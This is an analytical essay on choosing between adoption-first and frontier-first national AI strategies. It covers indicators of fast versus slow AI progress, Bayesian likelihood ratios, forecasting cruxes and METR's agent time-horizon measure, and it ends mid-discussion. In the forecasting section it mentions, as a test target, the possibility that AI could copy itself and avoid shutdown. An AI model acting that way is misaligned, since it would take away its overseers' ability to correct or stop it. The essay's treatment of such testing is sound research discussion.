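# Which signs should move a state between adoption-first and frontier-first AI strategy

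## What are the two strategies, and why does the choice depend on how fast AI improves?

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for what it will fund, restrict and export in artificial intelligence. Public debate about these plans mostly concerns the United States and China. Together they held about 90% of the world's computing power in AI clusters in May 2025, according to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. The two broad competing approaches are adoption-first and frontier-first. A state with an adoption-first strategy puts its main effort into spreading the use of AI at home and exporting its AI systems, while one with a frontier-first strategy puts its main effort into having and protecting the most capable AI systems.

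People who favour an adoption-first strategy usually expect a different future from those who favour a frontier-first one. In a fast world, AI progress speeds up, mainly because AI does AI research, and AI far surpasses human ability within a few years. In a slow world, progress stays steady or levels off, and its effects arrive as fast as organisations adopt it. Either strategy can fail badly in the wrong world. A frontier-first state in a slow world spends a fortune on a lead that rivals soon copy. If progress is fast, an adoption-first state fills its factories and hospitals with AI that is soon far less capable than a rival's, and it falls far behind both militarily and commercially.

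### What a state does under each strategy

An adoption-first government spends money to spread the use of AI. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, lists typical measures: tax credits and grants to bring AI and robotics into manufacturing, logistics and energy, retraining for workers displaced by automation, and public finance for digital infrastructure in poorer countries. Such a government places few restrictions on chips or models, because each one loses it foreign customers. It may even encourage its companies to give models away.

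A frontier-first government spends on the few developers who build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. It helps them get chips, electricity and scientists, bans the sale of advanced chips to rivals, and protects data centres against theft. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the extreme version as a second Manhattan Project, in which Washington might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad power over industry, and merge the competing laboratories into one.

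Almost nobody proposes a pure form of either strategy. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), another Foreign Affairs essay, interprets that title as implying a contest with one finish line. But the plan also identifies slow adoption as the key bottleneck. The practical question is therefore which strategy should get the next billion dollars, gigawatt, or hour of a president's attention.

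Chips show the conflict most plainly, because a chip serving customers in Riyadh can't train a model in Texas at the same time. Kahl and Mitre's *The Real AI Race* (2025) reports that in May 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need to "win the AI race" as a reason to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Officials under President Biden had cited the same race as a reason to keep chips from China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But Sacks defined winning by how widely American technology is used, saying, "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning."

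### Models, agents and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers can use it only through the developer's service. The difference matters to both strategies. An open-weight model spreads quickly and cheaply, which suits an exporter, but its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Closed weights are easier to protect, but rivals can still steal them. Rivals can also approach the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate its answers.

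An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running code, reading the results and trying again, sometimes directing other agents. *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026), an account of work at the AI company Anthropic, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to an agent, which took about two hours to trace the fault to one obscure setting and confirm a fix, work that normally takes two or three days.

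Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real bug report and the software it concerns, and counts a success if the model's repair passes the project's own tests. Favaro and Clark report that scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Once scores on a benchmark are that high, researchers can no longer use it to rank the best models or tell whether progress is speeding up.

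The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this. As Epoch AI explains, the index merges 41 benchmarks into one score per model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Epoch wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind. It assigns each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and predicts the model's score as

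$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases beyond that. The researchers can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Similarly, two pupils who never sat the same exam can be ranked if enough others sat both. This places a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale, even though no single test suits both.

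The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch set the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the 2025 model GPT-5 at 150. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026), put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. For strategy, the slope of the frontier over time matters most, because a steeper slope means faster progress. The Rosetta Stone paper lists detecting sudden acceleration, which automated AI research might cause, as one purpose of the method.

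Epoch treats a ten-point gain on its index as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that the size of the intervals depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Developers can also tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch reports some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far followers are behind the leaders. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

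### The case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the fullest argument for adoption in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND. He expects a "diffusion marathon" that will last decades, with no obvious finish line, and that the country that spreads AI most thoroughly through its economy will win. He contends that the United States is wrongly preparing for a sprint. Its national security officials expect the winner to be the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities, and they expect this to happen within a few years.

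Ding argues from history that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that can spread through a whole economy as electricity did. Such technologies raise productivity across the economy, and the resulting long-run growth supports geopolitical and military power. But the gains come late, because firms first need complementary inventions and people who know how to use them. In an interview in the South China Morning Post (2026), Ding says the Soviet Union was a leader in electrical innovation, yet by 1970 the United States had spread electricity furthest. Even there, productivity rose only four decades after the first dynamo, once engineers had developed steam turbines and other necessary additions. He would therefore judge a country less by its top laboratories than by its "diffusion capacity", meaning how well their breakthroughs reach a small business in Iowa or in inland China's Qinghai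 province.

The value of some policies depends on how soon AI affects national power. Export controls on chips slow China now, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry and to arrange supply chains that future controls cannot reach. In an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), Ding points out that if AI takes ten years rather than two to substantially affect national power, those drawbacks matter more and the benefits less. A Chinese chip industry that matures in 2035 matters on Ding's horizon, but someone who expects the decisive years to be 2027 and 2028 can reasonably ignore it.

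Alvin Graylin reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in his Asia Society essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026). He thinks rivals copy models too fast for any lead to last, and that even an army with the best model may be unable to use it. American military accreditation can take more than twelve months, he writes, and by recent reports planners of operations in Iran used a model that was 20 months old. If that is right, the Pentagon would lose a few months' lead at the frontier while waiting for accreditation. This supports faster accreditation at least as much as it supports a different national strategy.

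The weak point of the historical case is that none of the more than ten general-purpose technologies in Ding's book did any of the inventing. Electricity, for example, did not design better dynamos. Ding grants that AI could differ here, but points to a three-engineer team at OpenAI that built a product without writing code by hand. The team had to reorganise its work around the agents, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Ding argues that if three specialists needed such adjustments, a whole economy will need many years of them. That seems right about the economy, but the rival argument requires quick adjustment only from a handful of AI laboratories, which have the most skill and the strongest motive to adjust.

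### The case for the frontier

The case for a frontier-first strategy depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Favaro and Clark say that this has not happened and is not inevitable. But Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

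Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), argues that an advantage in chips turns into an advantage in algorithms. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more improvements in its algorithms, which let it get more from each chip. As models take over the research, a better model also shortens the wait for the next one. The company believes that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models.

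A small lead might matter much more if AI research speeds up. Suppose a follower always stays six months behind. If the frontier rises by one point a month on some capability scale, the follower is six points short. If automated research raises the pace to four points a month, the follower is 24 points short. The gap in ability has quadrupled, though the lag is still six months. If the leader's models speed up only the leader's research, the lag grows too. Segal concludes that in that scenario countries outside the top two never catch up, including middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea, which hope that adoption will count for as much as invention.

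Even people who expect AI progress to compound are unsure how strongly it would. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research as a whole would run at most ten times faster. Anthropic already faces a mild form of this limit, because its agents write code faster than its staff can review it. The company also has an interest in the debate, since it sells frontier models and recommends controls that would hobble its Chinese competitors. Its reasoning about compounding may still be sound, but its confidence about dates deserves some skepticism.

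Anthropic ranks "intelligence" first among four fronts of competition, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. But even Anthropic doesn't recommend focusing only on the frontier, and it warns that China could make up for having slightly weaker systems by putting them to use faster.

### Several races and eight possible worlds

Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Mitre, of RAND, argue that the United States and China are in five AI races, not one. The two countries compete to innovate, to bring AI into their armed forces and intelligence services, to spread it through their economies, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries will use to run it. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both sides should want to avoid. Kahl and Mitre think the United States narrowly leads the first race but is in a more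 precarious position in the others, so it could have the most advanced AI and still lose the wider competition.

Kahl and Mitre's account of five races is a useful corrective to the idea of a single AI race. It is less useful as a guide to spending, because they recommend action in all five, including strict export controls, security at AI laboratories, an industrial AI programme and cloud computing for the developing world. A government with limited power stations and attention needs to know which of these to favour, and under what conditions.

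Sullivan, who was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman make the choice of policy depend on three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, an AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it level off, with abilities that remain uneven? Once someone makes a breakthrough, is it easy or hard for others to catch up? Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on adoption while it waits to imitate? Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman propose a policy for each. Their essay leaves open whether to sprint, although Ding cites Sullivan's phrase about "God-like powers" as an example of the sprint mentality.

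The four worlds in which China races are the most instructive, because they hold one answer fixed and let the other two vary.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | Main American effort | Chip controls and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Reach and secure the frontier first, perhaps by national mobilisation | Tighten to the limit of what is enforceable |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Stay at the frontier, and harden the country against AI-enabled attack | Useful at best for buying time |
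| Five | Levels off | Hard | Get capable systems into wide use early, at home and abroad | Keep, but not where they hinder exports |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Make the spread of American systems a pillar of foreign policy | Little benefit, and possible harm |

Catching up is hard and China races in both World One and World Five. The two worlds differ only in their assumption about AI progress, but the main effort shifts from the frontier in World One to adoption in World Five. The same difference separates World Three from World Seven, though the shift in strategy is less clear-cut because Sullivan and Feldman still want the United States to innovate at least as fast as China in World Seven, to protect its military and its networks.

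How easily rivals can catch up affects how much of its technology the United States should share. Adoption is the main effort in both World Five and World Seven. In World Five, where copying is hard, Washington guards its model weights and keeps its export controls. In World Seven, where copying is easy, Sullivan and Feldman suggest it may do better to open-source or widely license safe versions of important systems, so that the world builds on those. In World Three, the United States must still fund frontier development even though rivals will soon have whatever it discovers, because even a short period in second place would leave it exposed.

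China's intentions affect how urgently the United States must act more than which strategy it should choose. If China were not racing in World One, the United States could drop the Manhattan Project but would still have to protect its lead. Sullivan and Feldman expect that Beijing would start racing overnight once Americans reached superintelligence. China's intentions are also hard to judge from outside. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a China that appears to lead in adoption and trail in self-improvement, though some of its developers are pursuing their own route to AGI through machines that learn by acting in the physical world.

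The three answers also influence one another, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge. American export controls make catching up harder, and Beijing's decision to race depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is improving. So a government that tightens controls because it believes in World One may help bring it about. Still, of the three answers, the one about the pace of progress most affects which strategy should get the main effort.

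### The date of arrival and the speed afterwards

People often confuse two questions about how fast AI will improve. Timelines concern when AI will reach some level, such as the ability to do all the intellectual work of a scientist. Takeoff speed concerns how quickly things change after that. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that most of the remaining disagreement about risk and policy comes from different views about takeoff speed.

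Cotra poses a thought experiment. Suppose that in 2028 AI can automate all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the classic fast-takeoff view, AI first improves itself for some months until it is far beyond human ability, then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On the view specialists call slow takeoff, the feedback loop also needs robots and factories to make the chips and the machinery behind them, so change is more gradual, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science would speed research up modestly or only keep it from slowing down.

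Even if all these people agree on 2028, they will still disagree about strategy because they disagree about what a lead is worth. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a centuries-long lead in weapons, the leading country can probably impose its will on the others, so being first at the frontier is worth almost any sacrifice. If it only means having somewhat better batteries six months earlier, the country that puts them into the most cars comes out ahead. Cotra's "slow takeoff" still counts as a fast world as defined above, because AI goes far past human ability within a few years. Only the sceptics expect a slow world.

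The distinction also clarifies the disagreement between Ding and Anthropic. Ding mocks the company for moving its date from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, and compares AGI to a basketball prospect who was always "two years away from being two years away". A missed forecast is a fair reason to trust the forecaster less, but the arrival date doesn't determine whether takeoff is abrupt. Ding's stronger objection, that AI will spread slowly, would hold even if Anthropic had the date right.

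People who agree on when AGI will arrive may still disagree about what it will be. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately mean something milder by it than those who expect it later. A government whose advisers told it only "AGI by 2028" could not tell whether to mobilise its laboratories or retrain its workforce. If it expected a late arrival and then a rapid takeoff, it could favour adoption for some years, provided it kept the chips, scientists and secure data centres it would need to change course. If it expected an early arrival and no takeoff, it could favour adoption straight away and worry much less about being able to change course.

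## What must an indicator do to tell a fast world from a slow one in time?

A government has to infer whether it is in a fast world or a slow one from evidence such as benchmark scores, prices, company announcements and employment figures, by judging which world makes that evidence more likely. A useful indicator should be much more likely to appear in one world than in the other, and it should appear early enough for the government to respond. It should also be hard for companies and rivals to distort, and it should not merely be a result of the government's own policy.

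### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how well a sign separates the two worlds. It is the probability of the sign in a fast world divided by its probability in a slow one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, uses this ratio as a multiplier:

$$\frac{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{slow}\mid\text{sign})}=\frac{P(\text{fast})}{P(\text{slow})}\times\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{fast})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{slow})}$$

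Suppose a government starts by giving a fast world a 30% chance, which is odds of 3 to 7. A sign with an 80% chance of appearing in a fast world and a 40% chance in a slow one has a likelihood ratio of 2. If it appears, the odds double to 6 to 7, and the chance of a fast world rises to 46%. Another sign has a 40% chance of appearing in a fast world and a 5% chance in a slow one, so its ratio is 8. If only that sign appears, the chance of a fast world rises from 30% to 77%. The second sign is much stronger evidence, even though it is half as likely to appear in a fast world, because it would rarely appear in a slow one.

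A dramatic development therefore teaches little if people expect it in both worlds. Benchmark results are a good example. *AI 2027* broadly predicts a fast world and *AI as Normal Technology* a slow one. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint essay from the two camps, describes a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. If that outcome has a probability of, say, 0.95 in a fast world and 0.9 in a slow one, seeing it would raise the government's estimate of the chance of a fast world from 30% to only 31%.

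If a sign has a deadline, its absence is evidence too. If the sign with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 fails to appear in time, the chance of a fast world falls from 30% to about 13%, because the sign would have appeared in four out of five fast worlds. If the sign with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05 fails to appear, the chance falls only to 21%, because the sign would be absent from most fast worlds too. Booking a flight on an ordinary website is a sign of the second type. The joint essay says none of its authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't do this reliably at the end of 2029. Continued failure at such tasks is therefore only weak evidence against a fast world, though many commentators find it reassuring.

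### The warning margin

A sign can separate the two worlds perfectly and still arrive too late. The warning margin is the time from the first appearance of the sign to the moment the response is needed, minus the delay in detecting the sign and the time the response takes:

$$\text{margin} = \text{lead time} - \text{detection delay} - \text{response time}$$

In a hypothetical case, AI agents first complete a certain kind of research project alone 30 months before the country needs a secure data centre for training frontier models. Evaluators take six months to confirm the result and convince officials, and construction takes 18 months, which leaves a margin of 30 − 6 − 18 = 6 months. If the officials ask for a second study that takes eight months, the data centre opens two months late.

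This calculation assumes that progress continues at the old pace after the sign appears, but in a fast world it speeds up. If the pace doubles, the same progress takes 15 months instead of 30, and the margin is −9 months even without the second study. A government that estimates lead times from past trends will therefore overestimate its margin in a fast world, where the margin matters most.

The margin after a sign appears depends on how long the response takes. If the government could tighten chip export licences in two months, it would still have 15 − 6 − 2 = 7 months to spare with the pace doubled. A late sign can therefore be enough for a quick measure, but anything that involves power stations or new buildings needs an earlier sign or preparation before any sign appears.

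The most direct evidence about automated AI research tends to arrive late. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It distinguishes leading indicators, which move before the change of interest, from trailing ones, which move after it. Benchmarks can lead, because a model has an ability before anyone puts it to use. Employment at AI companies can trail far behind, since AI could sideline researchers before the companies change whom they hire or fire. There may also be little data on AI's ability to choose research directions until shortly before AI can do the whole job. As a partial remedy, Toner and her colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI advances from engineering tasks to running experiments and then to proposing them. That speed may provide some evidence about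 when AI will reach the hardest tasks.

### Distortion and the effects of policy

Outsiders currently learn about automated research mostly from what companies choose to publish. Toner and colleagues note that companies have commercial secrets to protect and may share information selectively to attract investment. A company could exaggerate its progress to impress investors, or play it down to avoid regulation.

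A modest rate of false alarms can greatly weaken a strong sign. Suppose the sign with a ratio of 8 is a breakthrough that a company would announce, and that whenever the breakthrough hasn't happened, there is a 20% chance that some company announces it anyway. A government that sees only announcements will see one with probability 0.52 in a fast world and 0.24 in a slow one. The ratio drops from 8 to about 2.2, and an announcement raises the chance of a fast world to 48% instead of 77%. The sign was strong because it rarely appeared in slow worlds, and false announcements remove that advantage. Paying for independent verification may therefore be worth more than collecting more announcements.

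A measure can also fail without anyone cheating. Ajeya Cotra gives an example in a conversation with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, 2025). Programmers use the site GitHub to store software and list outstanding bugs and requests, called issues. One proposed milestone is the share of live issues that AI solves instead of people. But once AI can solve a certain type of issue, programmers will use it on all issues of that type, leaving only the ones it can't solve. Cotra calls this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. AI could therefore fail on most open issues year after year while its ability rose steeply.

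The government's own policy can also weaken a sign. Suppose the share of firms using AI has a 0.8 probability of passing some level in a fast world and 0.4 in a slow one. A generous tax credit for AI then raises these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.85. Before the credit, passing the level would have raised the estimated chance of a fast world from 30% to 46%. With the credit, it raises it only to 32%. Officials who forget to adjust for the credit will overreact. They could also look at countries or industries without such a credit.

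If a frontier-first government subsidises data centres because it expects a fast world, spending on them rises, and its officials may take the increase as proof that they were right. Export controls create the same problem because they can widen a rival's lag whether the world is fast or slow.

### Predictions from both sides

Officials should write down their signs and probabilities before the evidence arrives, because afterwards almost any result can seem to fit what they already believed. Toner and colleagues found that people on both sides of the debate had assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects fast progress could reply that the models only lack good software tools and will catch up quickly once they get them. If the share of automated tasks rises,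 the second person might see the start of an acceleration, while the first sees rapid progress towards the next obstacle.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for signs set in advance. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, belief in short timelines became widespread in the AI world in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Opinion swung back toward longer timelines in the second half of 2025. Then in early 2026, many experts suddenly predicted that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was imminent. A state that followed each swing would have changed direction three times in about 18 months, before most large projects could begin.

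Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) is one of the more careful attempts to set signs in advance. Newman, who chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI and later co-wrote the Georgetown report, laid out the slowest path to AGI he could argue for and the fastest he could describe "with a straight face", then looked for differences between them. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity.

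In his slow scenario, making models larger improves them less and less. Reasoning models keep improving, but mainly on well-defined problems with clear right or wrong answers. Agents disappoint, and people adopt AI unevenly, as they did the early internet. By 2035, AI is at least as embedded in daily life as the smartphone, but the world hasn't drastically changed. In the fast scenario, AI generates its own training data and does more and more of the research, so computing power can substitute for human data and talent. Even then, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a good deal of luck.

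The table sets out the main indicators Newman proposed, with the weakness that each has under the four tests.

| Indicator | In the fast scenario | In the slow scenario | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Improve on open-ended tasks as well as maths and code | Improve mainly where answers are clearly right or wrong | Evaluators find open-ended work hard to score |
| Agents | Pursue goals for hours on the open internet, and many people use them | Lose track of their plans and fall for scams | Use comes later than ability |
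| New techniques | At least one major breakthrough a year | One every few years | Experts can disagree about what counts |
| Larger models | A broad jump, like that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | A smaller jump, then slow gains | Research could speed up without larger models |
| Data-centre spending | Keeps growing geometrically | May pull back for a time | Subsidies or investor enthusiasm can sustain it in both worlds |
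| Use beyond early adopters | AI adapts to the job as a new employee would | Habit, regulation and vested interests slow it down | Can stay low in a fast world until very late |

On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of these indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. These deadlines make a lack of progress informative. He thought slow and unreliable progress on several indicators would be strong evidence that AGI wasn't near.

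Newman considered how much AI speeds up AI research more important than anything in the table, but he left it off his public list because he doubted that anyone outside the leading laboratories could see it. It would also be easy to misread. Even in his slow scenario, AI doubles the pace at which researchers work towards the breakthroughs they need, so a report that AI had made researchers twice as productive would fit both scenarios. To tell them apart, a government would need evidence of a much larger effect, or of one that kept growing.

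Newman also warned against treating slow adoption as a sign of slow progress. Regulation and vested interests can keep AI out of hospitals and law firms without slowing the labs that develop it. Adoption might then lag until AI was radically superhuman, when the incentive to get round the barriers would be strong. But slow adoption caused by sheer inertia would suggest slow progress, he thought, because the technology may not yet be flexible enough to fit into people's work.

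In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, defends a more specific reason to expect a slow world. He thinks AI must learn many jobs by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can progress. Developers have to wait for the data, and customers don't want to be test subjects while an AI travel agent or a self-driving car learns from its mistakes. If he is right, there is a limit to what faster laboratory research can achieve.

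Cotra and Narayanan discuss several observations that would count against the speed limit:

- Training on games, code or simulations carries over well to messy real-world tasks. The most convincing case for Narayanan would be a real-world ability developed purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.
- A small team of engineers builds an agent that does a task like shopping reliably, but too slowly and expensively to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
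- A general personal assistant that can send emails and book flights works well straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026.
- AI companies give their own systems broad authority, letting them lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums of money.

An expensive but reliable agent would give the earliest warning of these signs, because a costly prototype can exist well before a product that ordinary people buy. Checking whether one can be built is also fairly cheap. A government could pay a few engineers to build the most reliable agent they can, regardless of running costs, and to try again every six months. In April 2025, Cotra asked what would happen if someone tried this then, and Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable.

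The personal assistant is a more lopsided sign, because its appearance would force Narayanan to revise his view but its absence would hardly change Cotra's. In the world she worries about, companies put most of their effort into automating AI research and don't bother to perfect an assistant that will be much easier to build later. The effects reach everyone else late and all at once, so the useful evidence is inside the companies. Narayanan agreed that giving AI broad authority there would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He supported measures to make such authority visible, and Cotra said she planned to work on them.

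They differ more about method. Narayanan objects that forecasters favour narrow questions with clear yes-or-no answers. He would rather compare whole worldviews against a collection of indicators and let people judge which fits better. His approach can capture things that no single question does, such as whether agents are generally becoming dependable. It also leaves people plenty of room to explain away evidence, a habit that Toner and her colleagues observed. A government could reduce that problem by asking people from both sides to record their probabilities for each indicator before they judge the collection as a whole.

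### Which questions would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has tried to measure how much near-term questions could settle disagreements about AI risk. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a project in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of prediction), and half were experts who were worried about AI. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, 2025) also discusses the limits of such collaborations.

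The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, questions that would mostly be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe as much as possible. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why their estimates had changed.

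The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the disagreement between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people discuss far more often, did not seem to be strong cruxes.

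These numbers are small because a person's estimate today already includes what they expect to learn. A sceptic who thinks a dangerous result unlikely doesn't expect to change their mind, and a worried person who thinks it likely has already allowed for it. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, if one question could be expected to resolve most of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. The actual answer can still change one side's estimate a lot.

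The 5% is a poor guide to how much signs could settle about the speed of AI progress, because the project's question was about catastrophe, and someone could be sure of a fast world and still expect it to be safe. Speed is also closer to what people can observe by 2030, so good signs would probably settle more of that argument. Yet speed did matter to the project's disagreement. Both groups gave a chance of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which is a version of the disagreement about takeoff speed. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

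To find better forecasting questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked which plausible events would most change the interviewees' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates of that risk.

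McCaslin and her colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. A simple version of this measure is the average size of the change over both possible answers. The sign with a likelihood ratio of 8 moves the government's estimate by 47 points when it appears, but it appears less than one time in six, so its average effect is about 15 points. The sign with a ratio of 2 appears about half the time and moves the estimate by 17 points on average, so the weaker sign is slightly more informative on this measure. A monitoring programme needs some signs of each kind, because one that watches only for rare, decisive events will usually have nothing to report.

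Among questions due to have answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on two forecasting platforms. But even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, resolved only 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, resolved 1.7%, and a popular platform question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence resolved 0.14%. The exact ranking means little because there were only eight forecasters and some of their estimates were snap judgments, but the gap between the popular questions and the new ones is probably real.

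The top question is also of limited practical use as a warning, because mass deaths would come after the response was needed. Evidence that persuades sceptics may generally come too late. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether developers had made AI safe. Officials who share the superforecasters' standards will tend to get their most convincing evidence last. The shared crux about self-copying AI suggests a way to avoid this, because a controlled test can show sceptics a dangerous ability before anyone uses it outside the laboratory.

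## Does growth in the length of tasks that agents complete separate fast worlds from slow ones?

The best-known controlled test of AI agents measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an agent completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and many people now treat its graph of rising horizons as the main evidence that a fast world is coming. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, considers the measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

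The graph is good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but weaker evidence about whether a government is in a fast or a slow world, because steady exponential growth fits both. Measurements of the newest models are also so uncertain that a change of pace could go unnoticed for a year.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In one of the shortest, the agent has to say which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. In one of the longest, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster, which takes a person eight hours.

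METR first paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks without usable attempts, the researchers estimated the time. Agents then tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results.

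For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, the length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the agent's record. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about two hours.

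The 80% horizon matters more for adoption than the 50% horizon, since a firm that must check and redo half the work saves little. But the two horizons have doubled at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) concludes that after two more doublings, agents should complete with 80% reliability the tasks they complete half the time today.

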